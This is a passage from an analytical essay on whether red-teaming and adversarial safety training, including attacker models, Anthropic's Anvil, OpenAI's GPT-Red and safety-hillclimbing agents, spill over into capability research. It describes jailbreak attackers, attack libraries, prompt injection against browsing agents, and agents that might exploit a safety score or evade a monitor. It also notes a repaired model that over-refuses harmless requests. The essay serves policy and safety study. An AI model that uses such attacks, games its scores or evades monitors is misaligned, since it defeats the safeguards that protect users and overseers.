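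Most of AdvGame's gain on Arena-Hard disappeared without its pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two replies. A developer could use the same kind of judge to improve a model's replies on any subject.

The judge in *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lies between these two. The judge, attacker and defender take turns training, and the judge learns from labels chosen by a vote among several other models. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply, so the judge has to recognize useful content as well as harm.

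This training had little effect on general ability. Across three Qwen3 models and four tests of science, coding, mathematics and instruction following, seven scores rose by at most 2.6 points and five fell by at most 2.2. The success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on the largest model fell from 31.5 to 4.6 percent. Tan and colleagues hypothesize that the reward for helpful replies preserved the defender's ability. The four tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

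### Training code, diversity and records

How the code for training two roles affects a model's abilities depends on the reward the developer supplies. This code is also the easiest part to reuse, since much of it came from general-purpose work. Liu and colleagues took their format for private reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues built their system on TRL, a general library for reinforcement learning.

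Controls on diversity move between fields just as easily. Tan and colleagues adapted the similarity measures from Hong and colleagues' novelty method and turned each similarity x into a penalty,

exp(kx) − 1, where k = ln(11/6).

An attack with a similarity of one half to earlier ones receives a penalty of 0.35 before weighting, and an exact copy receives 0.83. The formula has no term for harm, and R-Zero and R-Diverse use similar penalties to keep their mathematics questions varied. Red-teaming has less to contribute to setting difficulty, because most attackers look for as many failures as possible. The rewards for intermediate difficulty came from research on mazes, mathematics and code.

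Evaluation records don't change a model unless someone trains on them. A table of success rates also has little effect when reused. Full transcripts are harder to classify. Those that record jailbreaks amount to stored attacks, while those that record failed tasks can guide training, as the list of recurring failures did in *Socratic-SWE*.

### Turning a safety loop into a mathematics trainer

Little of the two-role code is specific to safety, as a worked conversion of Liu and colleagues' loop shows. The conversion uses an invented problem, which is to find the average speed of a train that travels 60 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour and returns at 60. The trip out takes two hours and the return takes one, so the train covers 120 kilometers in three hours, and its average speed is 40 kilometers an hour.

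1. Replace the seeds. Mathematics problems with known answers take the place of the 26,000 harmful and harmless requests. The developer no longer needs a balance of the two kinds, which was there to stop the defender from refusing everything. A refusal to solve a problem is simply a wrong answer.
2. Replace the attack. Instead of rewriting the request, the attacker adds a remark below the problem, for example that the two legs are equally long, so the average speed lies midway between 30 and 60. A rewrite could change one of the numbers and make the stored answer wrong. The program now copies the problem itself, so the attacker's bonus for preserving the seed's intent can go.
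3. Replace the judge. A short program compares the final answer with 40. The classifier's three labels become one, right or wrong.
4. Simplify the reward. The solver gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the attacker receives the opposite.

The rest of the loop can be reused. One model still plays both roles, reasons privately in each, and receives a small reward for following the format. Half of the problems reach the solver without an attack.

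The method of combining the two roles' updates can also be reused. Liu and colleagues subtract each role's own average reward and divide by its own standard deviation. Suppose each role receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the model solves 80 percent of the problems with hints. The solver's average reward is then 0.6 and the attacker's is −0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Without the KL penalty, a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = +0.5 and a wrong one −2, while a successful hint has +2 and a failed one −0.5. If the loop pooled the roles, the average would be 0, and training would reinforce most answers and discourage most hints because the solver usually wins. Liu and colleagues found separate averages critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

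The table compares the result with Seirênes.

| Part | Safety loop | Converted loop | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model, two roles | One model, two roles | One model, two roles |
| Seeds | Harmful and harmless requests | Mathematics problems | Mathematics problems |
| Attack | Disguised request | Misleading hint | Misleading hint |
| Judge | Safety classifier | Answer checker | Answer checker |
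| Attacker's reward | Opposite of the defender's, plus a bonus for keeping the seed's intent | Opposite of the solver's | Fall in solve rate caused by the hint |
| Inputs without an attack | Half of the requests | Half of the problems | 8 of 24 attempts per problem |
| Keeping the roles apart | Separate averages | Separate averages | Separate queues and updates |
| KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No |

The main difference is the attacker's reward. Seirênes rewards the attacker for how much its hint lowers the solve rate, whereas the converted loop only counts failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison with the no-hint solve rate with preventing common failures of adversarial training. But the attacker does not choose the problem, and its hint does not affect the no-hint solve rate, so both rewards rank the hints for a given problem in the same order.

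The subtraction removes noise but doesn't change the underlying game. If the model can never solve a particular problem, every hint for that problem has an advantage of +2 in the converted loop, using the averages above, even though none of the hints made any difference. Over many samples these updates cancel out, because training cannot make every possible hint more likely at once. With only a few samples, however, training reinforces whichever hints happened to come up. Seirênes gives these hints a reward of 0, which makes training more efficient but requires eight extra attempts per problem.

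Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that Seirênes adopts "the shared-parameter trick" from earlier work on red-teaming and self-play. They list two differences: Seirênes aims to improve reasoning, and it trains on each attack immediately. The second difference holds for older red-teaming systems but not for Liu and colleagues' loop, which also trains on its own attacks as it generates them. Zhang and colleagues also describe Seirênes as the first system to combine a learned attacker that writes ordinary language, a single model in both roles, and a reasoning goal that software can verify. Liu and colleagues' loop already had the first two, and GASP, published three months before Seirênes, appears to have had all three.

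### Why neutral parts can still be dangerous

Attacker weights and attack files mostly contain knowledge of how to defeat safeguards, so they are of little use for mathematics but useful to someone who wants to defeat safeguards. "Capability-neutral" therefore means only that a part adds little to general ability, and such a part can still do harm directly.

Some parts are also easier to misuse than others. Anyone can paste a stored attack into a chatbot without training a model. Attacker weights take somewhat more skill to use, but they can produce new attacks after developers have patched the old ones. Two-role training code produces an attacker only after someone supplies seeds, a judge and computing power.

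Attacks often work on models that the attacker's developer doesn't control. Tan and colleagues rewarded their attacker for succeeding against several families of models at once. Over 16 rounds of training, the success rate of their 14-billion-parameter attacker rose from 22 to 68 percent against Qwen3-8B, from 13 to 32 percent against a DeepSeek model of the same size, and from 60 to 90 percent against a Llama-based model. The 60 percent success rate before training shows that an ordinary model with a few example techniques was already a serious threat to a weak target.

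Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks could work against less secure models. A developer can patch only its own model before publishing the attacks.

A policy of publishing only the parts that don't help build more capable models would therefore release the attackers and attack files and withhold the code and environments. This would limit the help to capability research, but it would also give the most help to people who want to misuse existing models. OpenAI did nearly the opposite with GPT-Red, describing the training method and withholding the attacker.

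### Attackers with no special training

A red team may not need to train an attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding weaknesses in the classifiers that guard its models against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6 with an automated system.

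The system, called Anvil, runs many Claude agents in parallel. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that researchers can give the agents starting strategies and that the agents then adapt to the target's replies. In biological security, Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more serious weakness than the human testers did in 23 of the 24 combinations and an equally serious one in the other.

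Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and agentic ability, and its success rate usually rises with the strength of the underlying Claude model. Capability research therefore improves this kind of red-teaming without further work on attackers, and Anvil has no attacker weights to classify as neutral or not.

Several parts of the system are specific to red-teaming, including permission to run the attacking model without its safeguards. When Anthropic left those safeguards on, they blocked up to 97 percent of the sessions in one test. Outsiders using a guarded Claude would have the same problem, unless they could switch to a capable model without safeguards.

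The tools around the agents can also be reused. An earlier Anthropic system could retract a conversation and try again, but it lacked Anvil's tools for measuring how close an attempt had come and for exploring more complex strategies. On a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. If the two systems ran on different Claude models, some of the improvement may come from the model. A developer who wanted faster programs instead of jailbreaks could run many agents in parallel with the same kind of feedback and mainly change how attempts are scored.

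Some knowledge of attacks still comes only from humans. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks by humans and by Anvil, the automated attacker, into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of the strategies, while 18 appeared only in the human attacks and six only in Anvil's. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so its advantage came more from using known strategies well than from having a wider range of them.

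Evaluation records also become more valuable when the attacker is a general agent. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut the time needed to compare classifiers from about a day to three hours, without changing their ranking. The library helps Anthropic improve its defenses, and it would be valuable to an attacker for the same reason.

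The library comes from tests in which a successful attack makes Claude reveal reasoning that Anthropic keeps hidden. The imitation stage in GameSmith showed that a strong model's worked solutions are useful for training a weaker one. Attacks that extract such reasoning could therefore help a competitor build a more capable model, unlike most attacks on safeguards.

The cybersecurity tests are another exception. The target model has to complete a whole simulated attack, and software tasks with a clear test of success work well for reinforcement learning. A developer could use the same tasks to train a model to hack better, which would make it both more capable and directly dangerous.

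### Safety improvement as a training environment

General agents can both attack and repair models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the benchmark results to choose what to try next. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

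Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, propose using such work as a training environment in which agents learn to do safety research. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours and one GPU to restore the safety of a Gemma model after it had been removed. The agent wrote training conversations, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, measured the result and tried again.

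The agent aimed to raise a score that rewarded five things: avoiding harmful help, answering harmless requests, giving valid reasons for declining, helping within permitted limits, and choosing the right kind of response. Certain failures disqualified a version regardless of its score, such as a refusal rate on harmless requests more than five percentage points above the starting model's. The agent could use 338 questions as often as it liked, and the version it finally chose was then tested on a separate set of 337.

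| Measure on the separate questions | Official Gemma | Safety removed | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The repaired model was less likely to give harmful help than Google's official version, but it refused about three times as many harmless requests. It exceeded the five-point limit by about two points, although it had met the limit on the questions the agent used for practice. Only 116 of the separate questions were harmless, so the overshoot could be chance. The combined score still rose, which shows why Skye and Eam worry that an agent might learn to exploit it. The results do not show whether Gemma kept its ability in mathematics or coding.

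Training Gemma might be neutral in effect if the score and its limits are good enough, but training the agent is unlikely to be. Skye and Eam did not train the agent, though they would like to explore doing so with reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded in this environment would practice diagnosing a model's failures, writing data to correct them, running experiments and choosing among the results, which developers also do to improve a model's mathematics. No experiment has yet measured how well these skills would transfer.

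A developer can also reuse the environment to build more capable models by replacing the safety score with accuracy on competition problems. The server, the fine-tuning code and the division into practice and test questions can all stay the same. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) describes its work as a step toward turning safety questions into scores that autonomous agents can help to improve. As general agents do more of the work, the safety-specific part shrinks to the choice of score, the test questions, the attack records and the permission to search for harmful behavior.

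Skye and Eam add that many important aspects of alignment, perhaps most, depend on context and are hard to quantify. Tasks whose scores are harder to design might keep more of the work specific to safety. One task they suggest is repairing an agent that evades a safety monitor. This would require more knowledge of oversight than refusal training does, but the agent doing the repair would still need the same general research skills.

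### The verdicts part by part

In the table, high confidence means that the verdict follows from what the part is or that several experiments support it. Moderate confidence means that one or two relevant experiments support the verdict, and low confidence means that it rests mainly on inference or on developers' statements without scores. The last column gives the risk if outsiders obtain the part.

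| Part | Neutral in effect | Neutral in reuse | Risk of direct misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker weights trained to get past refusals | Yes (moderate) | Mostly (low) | High |
| Attacker weights trained on mathematics | No, raises ability (moderate) | No (moderate) | Some |
| Stored attacks with refusals | Often not (high) | Yes (high) | High |
| Stored failures with worked answers | No, often raises ability (high) | No (high) | Low |
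| Attacks that extract hidden reasoning | Not tested | No (low) | High |
| Scenario environments with tools | Probably (low) | No (moderate) | Low, except for hacking tasks |
| Harm classifiers | Nearly (moderate) | Nearly (moderate) | Some, as practice targets |
| Judges of overall quality | No (moderate) | No (high) | Low |
| Two-role training code | Depends on the reward (high) | No (high) | Some |
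| Control of diversity | Probably (low) | No (high) | Low |
| Control of difficulty | Rarely used for safety | No (high) | Low |
| Success rates without transcripts | Yes (high) | Nearly (high) | Low |
| Full transcripts | Yes, unless used in training (high) | Depends on the task (moderate) | High for jailbreaks |
| Tools for running general agents, as in Anvil | Yes, when used only for testing (high) | No (moderate) | High with an unguarded model |
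| Safety improvement as a training environment | Probably not for the agent (low) | No (moderate) | Some |

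## How much this reuse speeds up capability research

A developer can reuse most of a safety loop to train a model in mathematics, but this speeds up capability research only if researchers would otherwise have had the technique later or spent more resources to get it. Suppose a technique makes capability research 1 percent faster for as long as people use it, and safety researchers publish it six months before anyone else would have. The field gains 1 percent of six months, or just under two days. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the gain is about five weeks.

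How much this reuse speeds up capability research depends on when someone else would have found the same techniques, which nobody can observe. The evidence therefore has to come from where capability researchers got their ideas and how good the alternatives were.

### Where the techniques came from

Wei and colleagues trace self-play SWE-RL back to game-playing programs, starting with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. They then discuss R-Zero, SPICE and Absolute Zero, and they adapted their bug injector's reward from Absolute Zero. They check that every changed file contributes to the bug by inverting mutation testing, a 1978 method for measuring the quality of software tests. Their related-work section covers software agents, reinforcement learning and training data, but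 not red-teaming.

Seirênes draws on a more mixed set of earlier work. Zhang and colleagues also mention AlphaGo, but in their appendix they credit adversarial training for image classifiers, reinforcement learning with adversaries (including PAIRED), and the red-teaming of language models by Perez and others. As examples of one model in two roles, they cite Constitutional AI, a safety method in which a model criticizes its own replies, and SPIN, a fine-tuning method for making weak models stronger.

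Citations show that researchers knew about earlier work and considered it relevant when they wrote the paper, but not that they needed it, because people also cite work they found after having the idea. A missing citation is weak evidence too. The appendix's discussion of red-teaming leaves out Liu and colleagues' safety loop, which closely resembles Seirênes. If Zhang and colleagues didn't know about that loop, they arrived at a similar design without it.

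In 2025, a developer who wanted a model to generate its own tasks already had the main methods without red-teaming research. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had one agent set tasks for another in 2017, and Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020, both before Perez and colleagues' work on red-teaming in 2022. GRPO came from research on mathematics.

Red-teaming probably contributed more to systems that train on misleading text, since it had shown that a language model can learn to write natural text that makes another model fail. But Zhang and colleagues also cite older experiments from outside safety research that lowered reading-comprehension scores by adding distracting sentences to passages. GASP and Seirênes appeared within three months of each other, so several groups could probably have developed the idea by 2026. Based on these dates, my best guess is that red-teaming gave this work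 a head start of months, not years, though no experiment can confirm it.

### Judging safety research by its side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Raising a safety score by making the model more capable therefore has an uncertain effect on total risk, and is a less clear improvement than raising the safety score alone.

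They anticipate the objection that some safety problems can only be studied with more capable models. They reply that many important safety problems are neglected and don't require more capable models, and that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for others to build the models. By this standard, training an attacker to reduce jailbreaks is a good project if other scores stay the same. Training one to improve mathematics is capabilities research, whatever its origins.

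Researchers can apply a benchmark test without guessing what would have happened otherwise, which makes the test practical but also limits it. A two-point gain in mathematics counts equally whether other researchers would have achieved it next month or in five years. If capability research is as crowded as Hendrycks and Mazeika say, one more contribution may change little.

Later work also shows how hard it is to predict side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika used a paper on image classifiers for their adversarial-training worksheet, and Zhang and colleagues name the same paper as a precursor of Seirênes. The paper's method passed the benchmark test in 2022, but four years later Seirênes, whose attacker writes ordinary language, improved mathematics scores. This doesn't establish that Seirênes needed the older paper, but it does show that a method's effect on its first model can be a poor guide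 to later uses.

### Correlating safety scores with ability

*Safetywashing*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and others, examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general ability doesn't explain. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

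For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which compares how the two rank the models. The correlation is 100 percent if the more capable model always ranks as safer, −100 percent if it always ranks as less safe, and near zero if the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers treat anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

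| Robustness test | Kind of attack | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Statements people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Suffixes found by optimization | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates collected from users | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by an attacker model | −42.8% |

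The older tests behave much like ordinary ability tests. The unaltered GLUE tasks behind AdvGLUE already had a correlation of 61.7 percent, so the attacks did little to make the benchmark measure something new. A developer could improve on these tests just by training a larger model and then present the result as a safety advance, which the researchers call safetywashing.

Jailbreak resistance did not improve with ability. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, but only the correlation for TAP is distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, which with 26 models requires a correlation beyond about ±39 percent.

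The researchers suggest that fixed adversarial tests are more prone to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. That can't fully explain the table, because the jailbreaks were also fixed prompts, prepared against other models. The kind of response a test requires also seems to matter. Adversarial NLI and AdvGLUE have correct answers that a better reasoner is more likely to find, while the jailbreaks call for a refusal. Image classifiers don't fit this explanation, because small optimized changes to an image leave its correct label the same, yet resistance to them had a correlation of −41.8 percent with accuracy.

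These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure what adversarial training does to any one of them. They can still help in choosing safety work, because working on a property adds little if it improves anyway as models get better. In the 2024 results, jailbreak resistance did not improve this way. The strongest models in the sample were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3-70B, both far behind current ones, and the researchers recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

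### Whether the spillover is small

The most detailed argument about spillover is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 for safety reasons, and it later became a standard way to turn language models into assistants.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that when safety research speeds up capabilities as a side effect, the speedup is usually a small part of total progress. Safety researchers are a small share of the field, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and each additional person working on the same problems adds less. In a footnote, Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI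 closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano extends the argument to adversarial training. He expects it to make AI systems more useful and therefore to attract the same objections, but he tentatively considers it worthwhile. He also argues that avoiding useful safety methods would delay progress only temporarily. People would underestimate what AI can do, then catch up suddenly, leaving less time to study systems close to the dangerous level.

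A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued in reply that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, and compared the product's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for many people to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect.

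They then narrowed the disagreement by putting numbers on it. The critic assumed total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and partly because the release might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. All of these numbers are guesses, and the delay estimates cover the whole product launch, of which RLHF was one part.

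Another commenter objected that Christiano's work had no net effect if other people would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. The reply is right, but it applies equally to harms and benefits. If a company would have built the same attacker a month later, a safety researcher who builds it now is responsible for only a month of extra safety and a month of extra capability. The head start is worth more if it lets researchers begin sooner on the next safety problem, which was Christiano's reason for working on RLHF.

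Reusing attacker models seems to speed up capability research only a little, because researchers could get much of the improvement without them. Training the attacker added little in Code-A1 and in Choi and colleagues' experiment on code repair. The hints in Seirênes added more, but ordinary training alone produced about half of that gain.

One of Christiano's premises, that safety research is small, has weakened since 2023, however, because OpenAI has trained an attacker with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Work on that scale can produce engineering that other teams in the company reuse. It also takes computing power away from capability research while it runs, so it is uncertain whether its short-term effect is to speed up that research or slow it down.

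### Why useful safety methods spread

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, treats the burden of safety methods as the main problem. An alignment tax is any extra burden from making a model behave as intended, and Leike distinguishes three kinds: lost performance, development expense, and delayed release. In a competitive market, customers who care about a lost ability can switch to a less safe product, and Leike suggests that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive.

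Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to recover it. If a safer model has to generate two answers and pick the better one to match the original's quality, it needs 100 percent more computing power. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it generates an average of 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 answers, or 30 percent more. (Leike gives 40 percent, which doesn't subtract the one answer the original model would also have generated on the harder tasks.) This measure would make the losses in AdvGame or Self-RedTeam easier to compare, although extra answers can't recover an ability if the model refuses every time.

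The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred the replies of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own example supports the link between a method's drawbacks and its adoption. They note that most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training, because it lowers accuracy, slows training and is harder to implement.

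Leike's "negative tax" and Hendrycks and Mazeika's "capabilities externality" both refer to the capability that a safety method adds. Leike sees this gain as a reason for companies to adopt the method, while Hendrycks and Mazeika see it as a possible harm. These views conflict only partly, because a company needs little persuasion to adopt a safety method with zero tax, and further capability gains do little more for adoption. OpenAI claims almost exactly zero tax for GPT-5.6, which it says resists prompt injection much better with no effect on normal capabilities.

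Lost performance matters much less for the attacker than for the defender. Leike makes a similar point about AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers. If such research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget, adding 1,000 percent to that cost would raise it to only 11 percent of the budget. An attacker used inside a company can likewise be slow, expensive and useless at other tasks, as long as it finds failures before the release date. Developers therefore have no commercial reason to make the attacker more capable in general.

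### Commercial value

A defense can speed up capability research by making a product easier to sell, even if it doesn't change any benchmark score. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps with more tasks, and describes using red-teaming with reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses. An agent that better resists attacks can safely handle more of a customer's files, messages and accounts.

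Suppose an agent reads 10,000 outside documents a month, one in 1,000 contains a planted command, and 6 percent of those attacks succeed. The customer then suffers about seven breaches a year. If training cuts the success rate to 1 percent, the customer can keep the agent's access the same and suffer about one breach a year, or let it read six times as many documents and still suffer about seven. The second option gets more work done for the customer and brings the developer more sales.

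A reduction of that size is realistic. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI tested attacks planted in documents separately, and reports that Sol resisted over 97 percent of them on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools.

Extra revenue can pay for more capability research, which is the route Christiano's critic had in mind for RLHF. For prompt injection, this route could matter more than the reuse of code, because the market for agents is large and customers will grant more access to agents that resist attack. But a company that sells agents has its own reasons to fix the problem, even without a safety team. Academic researchers who publish a defense therefore probably bring the fix forward by less than you would expect from its commercial value.

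### What developers can withhold, publish and report

OpenAI has published less detail about its attacker models as they have become stronger. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues published a detailed method for training attackers on both jailbreaks and prompt injection. For GPT-Red in 2026, the company only outlined the method and did not release the model. Withholding the model keeps a useful tool from real attackers. In ten scenarios that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often than a prompted GPT-5.5 and used fewer tokens.

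Withholding an attacker does little to slow capability research, because its weights are among the parts least useful for that research. It also prevents outside researchers from testing their own models against the strongest known attacks. Attackers also come from outside safety teams. Zhang and colleagues have released the code for Seirênes, whose hints mislead other companies' models. Wei and colleagues warn that a model trained to plant bugs and weaken tests could help someone write vulnerable software.

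Publishing defenses has a better balance of benefits and risks. Leike argues that developers should share alignment progress freely because everyone benefits when other people's AI is safer, and because sharing lowers development costs for companies with small safety teams. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly favor clearly defensive cybersecurity tools, such as threat detectors, over automated tools that break into systems to test them. Refusal data fits this advice well, but defenses against prompt injection fit it less well if the release includes the training environments, which also teach agents to do ordinary work. A developer could publish the defense method and a small set of test scenarios while keeping the large training collection private.

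Reporting changes in ability would take the least effort and resolve more of the disagreement than either of the other choices. The most useful figures would come from comparing the same model trained with and without the attacks on tests of reasoning, long tasks with tools, and harmless requests. *Safetywashing* adds that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its correlation with general ability. Neither figure would show whether a training loop is useful for another purpose, so developers would also have to say which parts came from capability research and which parts other teams have since adopted. Such reports also have a drawback, because capability researchers can learn from a published gain in mathematics which safety method to copy.
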